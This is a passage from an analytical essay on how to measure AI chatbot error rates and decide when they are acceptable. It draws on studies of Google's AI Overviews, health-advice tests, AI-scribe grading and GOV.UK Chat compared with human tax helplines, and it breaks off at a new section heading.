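An operator who does not want to price every error can set a separate limit for each use of a tool. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls this limit a failure budget and defines it as the maximum number of failures, weighted by severity, allowed per 1,000 requests. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity failure as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5.

| Class of use | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests | Examples |
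|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | 1 | Credit decisions, medical triage, legal filing |
| Customer-facing | 5 | Customer service, product recommendations |
| Internal productivity | 20 | Searching company files, summarizing documents |
| Experimental | 100 | Prototypes, research assistants |

The same model can then be good enough to search a company's files but too unreliable to assess loans. Bajaj wants lawyers, compliance staff and product managers to help choose the class before anyone chooses a model, so that a team cannot pick a class to suit the model it prefers.

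In Bajaj's example, a lender receives 100,000 credit requests in a month and observes one critical failure and one high-severity failure. Weighted by severity, they count as 5, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests, which uses 5% of the decision-critical budget. Bajaj's table shows 50% and a warning, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

The limits are open to question. Bajaj says they reflect regulated practice, and points to the EU's AI Act, international banking standards and British consumer protection rules, but does not derive the numbers from any of them. The limits are also very strict by the standards of current chatbots. At 90% accuracy, GOV.UK Chat would have produced 50 weighted failures per 1,000 answers even if all its errors had been of low severity, which is ten times the customer-facing limit.

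The weights have the opposite fault, because a critical failure counts as only six times as bad as a low-severity one. If tool A's severe errors are critical and its mild ones are low-severity, it produces 50 weighted failures per 1,000 answers, compared with 52.5 for tool B. The budget ranks A slightly ahead, although A does more harm than good and B is plainly useful. An operator could still use a budget but would need a much wider range of weights or a separate limit for critical failures.

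A budget also counts only the failures that somebody observes, so a chatbot that misleads pensioners without their noticing could stay within its budget indefinitely. Among 36 public incidents Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent, meaning they surfaced weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review.

### Health answers as a test case

Wrong answers to health questions can sound plausible and cause harm that people cannot always undo. In a study published in *BMJ Open*, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, summarized the study in *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, and Houston (2026) reported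 the 20% figure in an *Irish Times* column, *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*

An answer counted as problematic if a lay person who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm. This definition suits a measure of severity because it depends on what would happen if somebody acted on the answer. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on the other three subjects. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots refused to answer only two of the 250 questions.

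The result is a poor estimate of how often people get bad health advice today, because the researchers tested the chatbots in February 2025 and wrote the questions to push them towards misinformation. They acknowledge that such questions may have exaggerated the problem.

Other tests show how much a tool's results depend on which errors the assessors count. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study of four chatbots by Draelos and colleagues. Depending on the chatbot, 21.6% to 43.2% of answers to patients were problematic, but only 5% to 13% were unsafe. Llama had the highest rate of problematic answers, but it and GPT-4o had the same rate of unsafe ones, 13%. Counting only problematic answers would therefore have made GPT-4o look safer than Llama.

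Newer models seem to make fewer dangerous errors. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers a wrist injury. Its assessors found an inaccurate or misleading statement in 8 of 44 answers, all from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but none of the 44 met the test for potentially harmful advice. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* reports no harmful advice in 100 answers, though Kimi and Gemini more often left out key information. These samples are too small to rule out a rate of one harmful answer in a hundred. Illingworth put the bromide question to four chatbots in October 2026, and none repeated the mistake, but their answers had gaps. Omissions may now be the main problem, and readers have little chance of noticing them unless they already know what is missing.

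Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, have contained both sorts of error. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reports that one summary contained advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. In Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), specialists said this was the opposite of standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying. A patient has little reason to doubt such advice and may follow it at every meal.

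The summaries for liver tests listed normal ranges without explaining that these vary with age, sex and ethnicity. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reports that experts called the information dangerous because it could mislead people with serious liver disease.

Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the vast majority of its AI summaries were factual, and that they were about as accurate as featured snippets, the passages it already copied from web pages to the top of its results. In Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (2026), the company adds that its clinicians found several of the examples lacking in nuance but not factually wrong. Both statements could be true without answering the critics. A normal range that is correct for most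 adults can still lead a sick person to skip a doctor's appointment. And an average over all summaries, most of them presumably about harmless subjects, gives little information about the rate of severe errors.

### When the service does not know what is at stake

The main objection to weighting errors by severity is that a general service cannot know how much an error could harm a particular user. A student and a patient can ask the same question about liver tests. Treating both as patients burdens the student with warnings or refusals, but treating both as students endangers the patient.

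Setting thresholds by topic partly answers this objection, because the service needs only the average harm among the people who ask a given question and does not have to identify which of them are patients. Suppose the harm from an error is 4 for someone who is curious and 99 for someone making a medical decision. If 1% of the people asking how the liver works are making such a decision, the average is about 5 and the threshold is 83%. If half of the people asking for normal liver test results are looking at their own, the average is 51.5 and the threshold is 98%.

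Topic limits work badly if they are too narrow. Google removed summaries only for particular search phrases that the Guardian's investigation had flagged, according to Android Authority. A patient who worded the question differently could still have received a summary. A limit on the whole subject of blood tests would have protected more people, but it would also have withheld many good answers.

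Cautious defaults protect people when the service doesn't know what they have at stake. The simplest is a warning, but it helps only those who see it and take it seriously. Google says that its summaries tell people when they should seek expert advice. Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the company gives these warnings too little prominence. A better default is to put the condition in the answer. GOV.UK Chat could have told the pensioner that they can keep the heating payment if their total taxable income is £35,000 or less. Every reader would have a few more words to read, but someone with other income would be protected even if they stopped at the first line.

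The service can also reduce severe errors by asking users clarifying questions. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a severe error loses 100, and each question loses 0.1 for the user's time. Asking one question before every answer is then worthwhile if it turns one severe error per 1,000 answers into a right answer, since that gains 101 points and the questions lose 100. But the questions have to cover the relevant facts. If the model has overlooked an income limit, it won't ask about income, and a user who has never heard of the limit won't mention their income.

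Even when a service has the relevant information, it may not use it. *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes a test in which Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, ran more than 2,600 searches from children's accounts with Google's SafeSearch filter on. The researchers found inaccurate information, instructions for making deepfakes and poor handling of mental health crises. Google disputes the findings. If they are right, Google's AI did not adjust its answers to the risk in those searches, even though the accounts showed that the user was a child.

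## How error rates are measured

The break-even formula requires a measured error rate. That rate depends on which questions the testers ask, whether they count wrong claims or wrong answers, how strict the grading is, who does it and how many cases they check. Two careful testers can therefore publish very different error rates for the same tool.

### A test of Google's AI Overviews

The AI start-up Oumi tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews at the request of *The New York Times*, whose article also appeared in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). According to the article, Oumi searched Google for the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Between the two tests, Google upgraded the model behind the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%. But among the correct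 answers, the share that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

One overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, though the museum opened in 1986. A reader could not have determined the correct year from the three sources it linked to, which were a Facebook page without the date, a travel blog with inexact information and a Wikipedia article that gave both years.

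These figures rest on fewer cases than the article suggests. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that Oumi assessed only the 1,609 February overviews whose links all pointed to a passage it could locate. Of these, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Only 158 questions had usable overviews from both rounds, and among these, correct but unsupported answers rose from 37% to 56% of all overviews. As a share of correct overviews, they rose from about 42% to 60%. If the two rounds are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on that rise is roughly plus or minus 11 percentage points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain.

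Google rejected the study, objecting that the questions do not reflect what people search for, that SimpleQA is full of errors, and that Oumi used one AI to grade another. Ortiz quotes the company's statement at length in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*.

### Which questions to ask

Google is right that SimpleQA is not a sample of ordinary searches. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains that OpenAI's question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from the company's own models was wrong. One question is which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that this selection raises the failure rate, and that OpenAI designed the test for models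 without internet access. Maarten Sap, who researches language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's objection was "somewhat valid". On simple everyday lookups, AI Overviews probably make fewer errors than Oumi found.

In another respect, SimpleQA is too easy, because each question must have a single indisputable answer that does not change over time. This rule excludes the pensioner's heating question, since the answer depends on the pensioner's other income. A SimpleQA score therefore gives almost no information about how often a tool leaves out conditions or states outdated facts.

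In a later study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and got an overview for 7,583 of them. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted 2.7% of all claims, did not address 7.0%, and conflicted with each other on the rest of the unsupported claims. The researchers did not check whether the claims were true, so their result does not confirm or refute Oumi's 91%.

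Trending searches aren't typical either. More than half of them were about sport, and only 278 were about health, of which 74 produced an overview. Lists of trending searches pick up sudden bursts of interest, so they tend to miss everyday questions such as those about drug doses. The best sample would be a random draw from all the questions people put to the tool, which only Google has. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data of its own. In a result Google has published, Gemini 3 working without search was wrong 28% of the time. Google says the overviews do better because they draw on search results.

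The choice of questions can matter more than their number. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a perfect result on one set of questions puts no limit on the error rate for a different set, unless the tester can show that the two are alike. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test requests with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. The test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages.

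A test that deliberately includes many hard questions will overstate the average error rate, but the operator can correct for this if it knows how common each type of question is. Suppose that 90% of a court's questions are routine, with an error rate of 3%, and 10% are complicated, with an error rate of 30%. The true average is 5.7%. A test with equal numbers of each would give 16.5%, but the operator can recover the 5.7% by weighting the two error rates 90 to 10. Without knowing those proportions, the operator can still use the test to find faults, but not to estimate how often they occur.

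### Claims, answers and conversations

Oumi's results look much better by claim than by answer. Its 1,609 overviews contained 4,876 claims, of which the cited sources supported 67%, but only 39% of the overviews were correct with every claim supported. An answer with several claims has several chances to go wrong. If each claim fails with probability c, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with m claims contains at least one failure is

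1 − (1 − c)^m

The overviews that Xu and colleagues checked had about 13 claims each. If the 11% of claims that were unsupported were scattered at random, 78% of the overviews would contain at least one. Unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same answers, so the real share is probably lower, but it could still be several times 11%.

The two studies measured unsupported claims differently, so the drop from 33% to 11% doesn't show that the overviews improved. Oumi found only about three claims per overview, so each claim was larger and easier to fault. It also compared claims with the specific passages Google had linked to, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page. A claim supported two paragraphs below the linked passage would therefore fail in Oumi's study but pass in Xu's.

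The error rate should be measured on whatever the user acts on. For someone who wants a date, that is a single claim. For a pensioner, it may be the whole answer, including any condition attached to it. An executor may need six answers in a row to settle an estate. If each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 26%, though a later answer may reveal an earlier mistake.

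Published figures do not always make the unit clear. Kaur gives the example of a safety test in which Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, gave at least one harmful response to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, and the share of those that were harmful could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%.

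### How strict to be

The clearest evidence on strictness comes from medicine, where AI scribes draft doctors' notes from consultations. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) is a census of the errors in 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from the same 142 consultations, none of which involved real patients. In one telephone consultation, the doctor said an examination was impossible, but one scribe's note included a physical examination of the patient's rash.

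An AI model first proposed 13,678 possible errors and discarded those it considered unimportant. A panel of two models then tried to refute the remaining 5,898, and a third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of these. The count also depends on whether repeated reports are grouped, because the model often reported the same mistake several times. One method of grouping gave about 265 distinct errors.

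Fox and colleagues then tested how much the result depended on the reviewer. They compared four ways of reviewing 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the notes. Under the strict instruction, the model was to reject a possible error whenever rejecting it was at all defensible. Under the lenient one, it was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record, even if the fault was minor or arguable.

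| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The share of notes found to have an error ranged from 28% to 97%, although the notes were the same throughout. Changing only the instruction given to Claude Opus 5 produced that whole range. Changing the model while keeping the strict instruction doubled the share.

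Strictness also affects which errors count. In the full census, the panel upheld 32% of the possible errors in doses and measurements but only 6% of the possible omissions. A reviewer can check a number against the transcript but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note, so a strict review may undercount omissions. Strictness also changes how products compare. The share of possible errors upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best under the strict review, but 1.2 times as high under the lenient one, and the two worst scribes swapped ranks.

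Two clinicians reviewed samples of the suspected errors without knowing the panel's verdicts. They judged 32 of the 33 that the panel had upheld to be genuine, but also all 13 that it had rejected. This suggests that clinicians' own standard is closer to the lenient one. However, they accepted all but one of the suspected errors, so they may simply have been inclined to agree that a suspected error was real.

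Fox and colleagues say that neither end of the range is the true rate. An operator still has to choose a definition of error, and should use the same one to estimate how much harm an error does. Suppose a review with a narrow definition finds errors in 28% of notes, and each of those notes does 10 units of harm, an average of 2.8 across all notes. A review with a broad definition flags 97% of notes, but if the additional faults are harmless, the average harm per flagged note is about 2.9 and the total is unchanged. An operator who multiplied the 28% from the narrow review by the 2.9 from the broad one would get 0.8, less than a third of the real harm.

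### Graders and answer keys

Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so large tests mostly rely on AI graders. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether each overview was correct and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the sources supported it. Google's objection to this is most serious when errors are rare. Let e be the tool's true error rate, f the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong, and m the share of wrong answers that it misses. Then

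reported error rate = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f

With f at 2% and m at 10%, a tool with a true error rate of 10% has a reported rate of 10.8%, which is close enough for most purposes. A tool with a true error rate of 1% has a reported rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate.

When OpenAI checked its question-answering benchmark SimpleQA, a person answered 1,000 of the questions, and an AI grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read those 56 and found that 15 were right. The grader had wrongly failed only 1.5% of all the answers, but those made up more than a quarter of the errors it reported.

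An operator who knows f and m can work backwards to the true rate:

e = (reported error rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

Finding out how often the grader is wrong requires people to check some of its work. Webb describes a hand check of 25 correct overviews, in which HallOumi made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negative ones. That sample is too small to establish the grader's error rate. Xu and colleagues had two people check 100 of their grader's verdicts, and 98 agreed with the human judgement. But the model that split the overviews into claims missed about 17% of the facts in them, so the grader did not assess those facts. Of Oumi's two results, the 91% for accuracy is more reliable, because comparing a date with a known answer is easier than deciding whether a passage supports a sentence.

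The known answers can be wrong. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. Some are ambiguous, and others have more than one right answer. For example, 2014 and 2015 are both correct answers to a question about the year an exhibition in Vancouver displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, presents a cleaned set of 1,000 questions with fewer duplicates and wrong answers.

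Google is right that the test contains faulty questions, but they make little difference to the result. Even if every one had been wrongly counted against the overviews, correcting for them would raise the measured accuracy only from 91% to about 94%. According to Webb, Gemini models' scores on the original and cleaned versions of the test differ by no more than about three percentage points. The faults also can't easily explain the rise from 85% to 91%, since Oumi used the same answer key both times.

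A 3% fault rate in SimpleQA would matter far more when testing a more accurate tool. A flawless chatbot would score only about 97%, so nobody could use that test to show that a chatbot is 99% accurate. A court that wants near-perfect answers first needs an answer key with almost no errors, which is hard to write if lawyers disagree about what a complete answer should include.

### Alaska's 16 questions

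Alaska's court system used human reviewers to check answers from the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), its chatbot for settling estates. Early versions told people who needed legal help to try the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. NBC News reported that the developers wrote 91 test questions, such as which form transfers the title of a dead relative's car. Jeannie Sato, the court's director of access to justice services, said that running and evaluating all of them took too long, so the team cut the list to 16. Court Leader's Advantage reports that the shorter list had 15 questions.

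A perfect score on so few questions would be weak evidence of the 100% accuracy that Marz wanted. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent questions is (1 − e)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 16 questions the bound is about 17%, because a chatbot that gets one question in six wrong would still answer all 16 correctly about one time in twenty. For 91 questions the bound is 3.2%. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions, all answered correctly. For n questions the bound is approximately 3 / n, a rule Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The bound never reaches zero, so no test can show that a chatbot is always right.

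Finding one error considerably raises the upper bound on a tool's true error rate. One error in 91 questions puts the 95% upper bound at 5.1%, and showing a rate below 0.1% with one error would take about 4,700 questions.

For Alaska these bounds are only illustrative, because the team picked its 16 questions by hand. They included questions AVA had previously answered wrongly, complicated questions, and basic ones that people were likely to ask. The previous failures make the test harder than ordinary use, but the developers had refined AVA's answers after earlier rounds of testing, so it could do better on these questions than on new ones. NBC News does not report AVA's score on the 16 questions.

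The team also lowered its goals. It had hoped AVA could replicate the help people get from staff at the court's self-help center. Marz told NBC News that the team was no longer confident of this, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete.

The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page still offered the chatbot in May 2026, four months after its release. The court system warns users that AVA may make mistakes and tells them to check each answer against the linked pages. It keeps transcripts and says it may work with outside organizations to audit the answers and publish a report. No accuracy results since the launch appear to be public.

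### How severity affects the number of cases

The number of questions a test needs depends on how much harm an error does. When people would otherwise get no answer, the break-even formula tolerates an error rate of up to 1 / (1 + L), where L is the cost of a wrong answer. Combining this with the 3 / n approximation gives

n ≈ 3(1 + L)

| Questions answered without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Enough if L is no higher than |
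|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | about 5 |
| 91 | 3.2% | about 30 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 999 |

Sixteen representative questions might be enough to test a chatbot that gives a court's opening hours, but probably not one that answers questions about inheritance.

This calculation ignores the cost of waiting. Kaur takes it into account by using a loss ratio, the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. The paper is about red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, but the same reasoning applies to severe errors. Kaur compares an unsafe model, which does harm at rate p, with a safe one that does harm half as often. A test with no harmful results is less likely for the unsafe model, by a factor of

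[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

If the operator initially thinks that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that the loss ratio is 100, it should release the model only if this factor is 1/100 or less. That takes 915 cases if p is 1%, 9,204 if p is 0.1% and 92,097 if p is 0.01%.

The loss ratio has a modest effect on the number of test cases needed. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 460 cases when p is 1%, whereas a tenfold fall in p requires ten times as many. Testing for severe errors takes many cases mainly because an operator can tolerate such errors only if they are very rare.

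The operator can save a lot of work by separately testing subjects where errors are dangerous. If 5% of questions are about legal deadlines, a random sample would need about 60,000 questions to include 3,000 about deadlines, whereas a test of only deadline questions would need 3,000.

Running such a test with 3,000 queries would cost less than $17, based on one setup in which 20 AVA queries cost about 11 cents. But if a lawyer took ten minutes to review each answer, the review would take 500 hours. An AI grader could read all 3,000 answers and flag only the suspicious ones for the lawyer, but the operator would then have to show that the grader rarely misses an error. A small hand check would not be enough, because even if the grader makes no mistakes on 25 cases, its error rate could still be as high as 11%.

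Adding reworded versions of the same questions to a test provides less information than adding new questions. To account for this, Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions of each question and a correlation of 0.1, 300 cases provide only as much information as about 158 independent ones. If the chatbot nearly always gets all versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the 300 cases provide little more information than 30 independent ones.

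Alaska's transcripts would make a better sample than either of its lists because they contain questions that people actually asked. Reviewers could draw one question at random from each of 300 conversations. If they found no errors in the answers, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1%. This would take a little over three times as much work as reviewing the original 91 questions once.

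## Comparing the tool with the alternatives people have

A tool that is wrong 10% of the time is a good replacement for a helpline that is wrong 20% of the time, but a bad one for a helpline that is wrong 3% of the time. An operator therefore needs to compare a tool's error rate with the alternatives before deciding whether to release it. For a tax question, the alternative may be a helpline, a web search, official guidance or no answer at all. GOV.UK Chat is a good case for this comparison because its developers have published several rounds of test results and a minister claimed that it was more accurate than people.

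### GOV.UK Chat's testing and launch

The Government Digital Service built its first prototype in July 2023. Civil servants tried to break it, a dozen users tested it, and the developers then invited 1,000 people to a private pilot. The Government Digital Service reported in January 2024 that the answers were not accurate enough, but did not publish the accuracy it had measured or the accuracy it wanted.

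The developers judged later versions on six criteria, which the Government Digital Service lists as groundedness, relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, factual completeness, reliability and reputational safety. Each new version had to improve on at least one without getting worse on the others. That rule makes every version better than the last, but it doesn't determine when a version is good enough to release.

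Two public pilots followed. In one, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the other, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in the GOV.UK app. According to the Government Digital Service, accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, so the share of inaccurate answers fell by more than half. The standard was strict because it counted partial answers as inaccurate, and these made up many of the failures. Reviewers assessed the answers to 1,338 questions from the app pilot. If the 90% comes from that review, its margin of error is about two percentage points.

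Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. The newest models were more accurate but slower. The developers prioritized accuracy, although users in a test were more satisfied when answers came faster.

Users' ratings hardly changed as accuracy improved. In the 2023 experiment, nearly 70% of respondents found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the later survey of app users, the figures were 73% and 64%. Both surveys were small, with 157 responses in the first and apparently 45 in the second, but they suggest that an operator can't rely on satisfaction ratings instead of measuring accuracy.

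The chatbot became available to all app users, without publicity, on March 26, 2026, and officially launched on May 14. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) says the chatbot performed as well as in the recent pilot, but gives no accuracy figure. The developers appear not to have published one from live use since.

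None of these accounts gives a numerical release threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether 90% met a target the developers had set in advance or whether they decided afterwards that it was enough. The Government Digital Service does say that the chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer AI assistants. That comparison is useful for people who would otherwise ask ChatGPT, but not for those who would ring a helpline.

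### How accurate human advisers are

Ian Murray claimed that the chatbot was much more accurate than human advisers. Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026) takes the claim from *The Times* but quotes no figures to support it. Audits of tax helplines come closest to testing the claim.

Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, examined the helplines of the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC). Its report, *Customer service* (2024), gives the results of HMRC's own review of about 0.1% of its calls and letters. For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada rang the tax agency 167 times with general questions and checked a sample of recorded calls.

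The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026) covers 91 unannounced visits to walk-in tax offices, where its staff asked one of three set questions each time. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) covers 200 recorded telephone calls.

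| Service | What the reviewers checked | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | General questions; partial answers count as inaccurate | 90% |
| British tax helplines and letters | All kinds of query; only financial accuracy counts | 97% |
| American tax phone lines | Calls mostly about the caller's own account | About 93% |
| American walk-in tax offices | Three general questions, on the 61 visits where staff gave full assistance | 54% |
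| Canadian tax helplines, auditors' calls | General questions | 17% on individual tax, 54% on business tax, 56% on benefits |
| Canadian tax helplines, recorded calls | General questions | 50%, 80% and 89% on the same subjects |
| Canadian tax helplines, recorded calls | Questions about the caller's own account | 93%, 71% and 98% on the same subjects |

Murray's claim is plausible for general questions about the rules, which are the only kind GOV.UK Chat answers. Human staff often got such questions wrong when auditors asked them. Staff did much better on most questions about a caller's own account, but the chatbot can't answer those because it has no access to people's accounts.

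The difference in standards also favours Murray. The Canadian auditors scored completeness separately from accuracy, and found that 56% of the answers about benefits were accurate but only 33% were complete. GOV.UK Chat's 90% is closer to a measure of completeness, so human advisers would probably score below 56% if GOV.UK Chat's assessors marked them.

The British figure suggests the opposite, though it is weaker evidence than it looks. HMRC's sample included changes of address and other queries that could not be financially inaccurate, and HMRC cannot separate them out. If these queries made up half of the sample, accuracy on the rest was 94%. It would be as low as GOV.UK Chat's 90% only if they made up 70%. The same review found that advisers had not fully followed procedures in 34% of cases, but a breach of procedure need not mean a wrong answer. According to the National Audit Office,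 89% of calls in 2008–09 met HMRC's standard for accurate advice, which is close to the chatbot's figure.

The results also depend heavily on which questions the auditors chose. In the American offices, 20 of the 28 wrong answers were to one question, about how to recover a share of a joint refund when the government takes the refund to pay a spouse's tax debt. That question might be hard for a chatbot too. TIGTA chose which offices to visit based on where it had staff available, and says the results do not represent all offices.

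A proper test would put the same questions to the chatbot and to human staff, and have the same people mark both sets of answers. No published test of GOV.UK Chat does this. The Canadian auditors came closest when they put six tax questions to the agency's own chatbot, Charlie, and publicly available AI tools. Charlie answered two correctly and the public tools answered five. Five out of six is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 36% to over 99%, so the test shows little more than a difference between chatbots.

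Poor results from human staff may also be cheap to fix. IRS employees have a program that produces the answer from a taxpayer's responses to a series of questions, and TIGTA used it as its answer key. Staff gave wrong answers partly because they did not always use the program, although the IRS requires them to. At the Canadian agency, accuracy and completeness made up 9% of an agent's performance score, while call length and keeping to schedule made up 45%. An operator choosing between a chatbot and a helpline should therefore consider how good the helpline would be if the chatbot's budget went to improving it.

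### Answers that leave out the exception

The main criticism of GOV.UK Chat is that its answers can be right in general but omit the exception that matters to the person asking. Bearing & Course Advisory recounts an example from *The Times*. A tester asked what would happen to their tax-free childcare if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. In fact, people who expect an adjusted net income above £100,000 are ineligible. Someone with a total income of exactly £100,000 would still qualify, so the conclusion could be correct. But a few pounds of interest on savings could take them over the limit, which the answer had treated as irrelevant.

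Independent tests since the launch have found more such omissions. LITRG asked whether capital gains tax was due on a house given to a sister, and the chatbot said no. Tax may be due, because the rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value. When Which? asked about tax on rent, the chatbot correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance and the registration deadline, but did not mention that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses. Both organizations also got some good answers. LITRG's results suggested an accuracy below 90%, but its sample was small and covered only tax.

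The chatbot's sources may explain some of the gaps. LITRG notes that the chatbot draws on general GOV.UK guidance and not on HMRC's manuals, so it cannot tell users about an exception that appears only in a manual.

Bearing & Course Advisory argues that human advisers have an advantage over the tool because they can ask for more information, look up the person's circumstances or pass the question to an expert. The audits show that they often do not. One fault TIGTA found on the telephone lines was that staff had not asked enough questions to understand the problem. On 19 of its 91 office visits, employees such as front-desk greeters gave incomplete or inaccurate answers after a brief exchange, without going through the required prompts. Human advisers also commonly leave out conditions, so a fair comparison would count that error against both them and the tool.

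### Web searches, documents and unanswered calls

Nobody seems to have measured how often people who search GOV.UK reach the wrong conclusion. When readers of the 2024 results asked how the chatbot compared with search, the Government Digital Service replied that it had not compared them directly because its existing measures of search were unsuitable. Its later research included 99 usability tests in which each participant did five timed tasks. Giving half the participants the chatbot and half the ordinary website would have answered the question, but the published findings include no such comparison.

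The official page may be accurate, but people still have to find it, understand it and work out how it applies to them. A pensioner reading the guidance on heating payments may stop before the income limit, just as a chatbot user may stop after the first line of the answer. An evaluation should therefore compare what people believe after reading the page with what they believe after reading the chatbot's answer.

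A web search now often produces an AI answer too. Broome (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, quotes an example from Britain's Department for Business and Trade. Someone searched Google for the cost of setting up a charity, and the AI Overview gave £40 by post or £13 online. The department gives the correct fees as £124 and £100, but those are for incorporating a company, and a small charity does not have to be a company. For people who would have relied on the overview, GOV.UK Chat needs only to be better than Google's AI. If Google's AI improves, a government chatbot could stop being worthwhile even if its own accuracy stays the same.

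Many people who ring a helpline get no answer. Of more than 32 million calls to the Canadian agency in 2024–25, about 10 million reached an agent. The IRS answered 28 million of 68 million attempted calls. In the first 11 months of 2023–24, HMRC answered two thirds of callers' attempts to speak to an adviser, and those who got through waited nearly 23 minutes on average.

Unanswered calls can outweigh a difference in accuracy. Take a helpline that answers two thirds of its callers and is right 97% of the time, and a chatbot that answers 88% of its users and is right 90% of the time. These match the figures for HMRC and GOV.UK Chat, although the two accuracy figures rest on different standards. If a wrong answer costs L, the average values per person are

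helpline: ⅔ × (0.97 − 0.03L)

chatbot: 0.88 × (0.90 − 0.10L)

The chatbot is worth more than the helpline only if L is below about 2.1. If we subtract a fifth of the value of a right answer for each caller who gets through, to account for the wait, that threshold rises to about 4.1. The chatbot is then the better choice for everyday questions, but the helpline is still better for people with a lot at stake, even with the wait.

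Including unanswered calls in the baseline gives an operator an incentive to let its helpline get worse, because that makes its chatbot look better. Callers to HMRC waited five minutes on average in 2018–19. For three months in 2023, HMRC closed its helpline for people who file their own tax returns, and it did not quantify the effect on customers in its proposals for reducing telephone services. Canada's tax agency used to aim to answer 80% of calls within two minutes, but since 2019 its target has been 65% within 15 minutes. A chatbot should have to beat the helpline as it was before any cuts the chatbot is meant to make possible.

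### Stricter standards for machines

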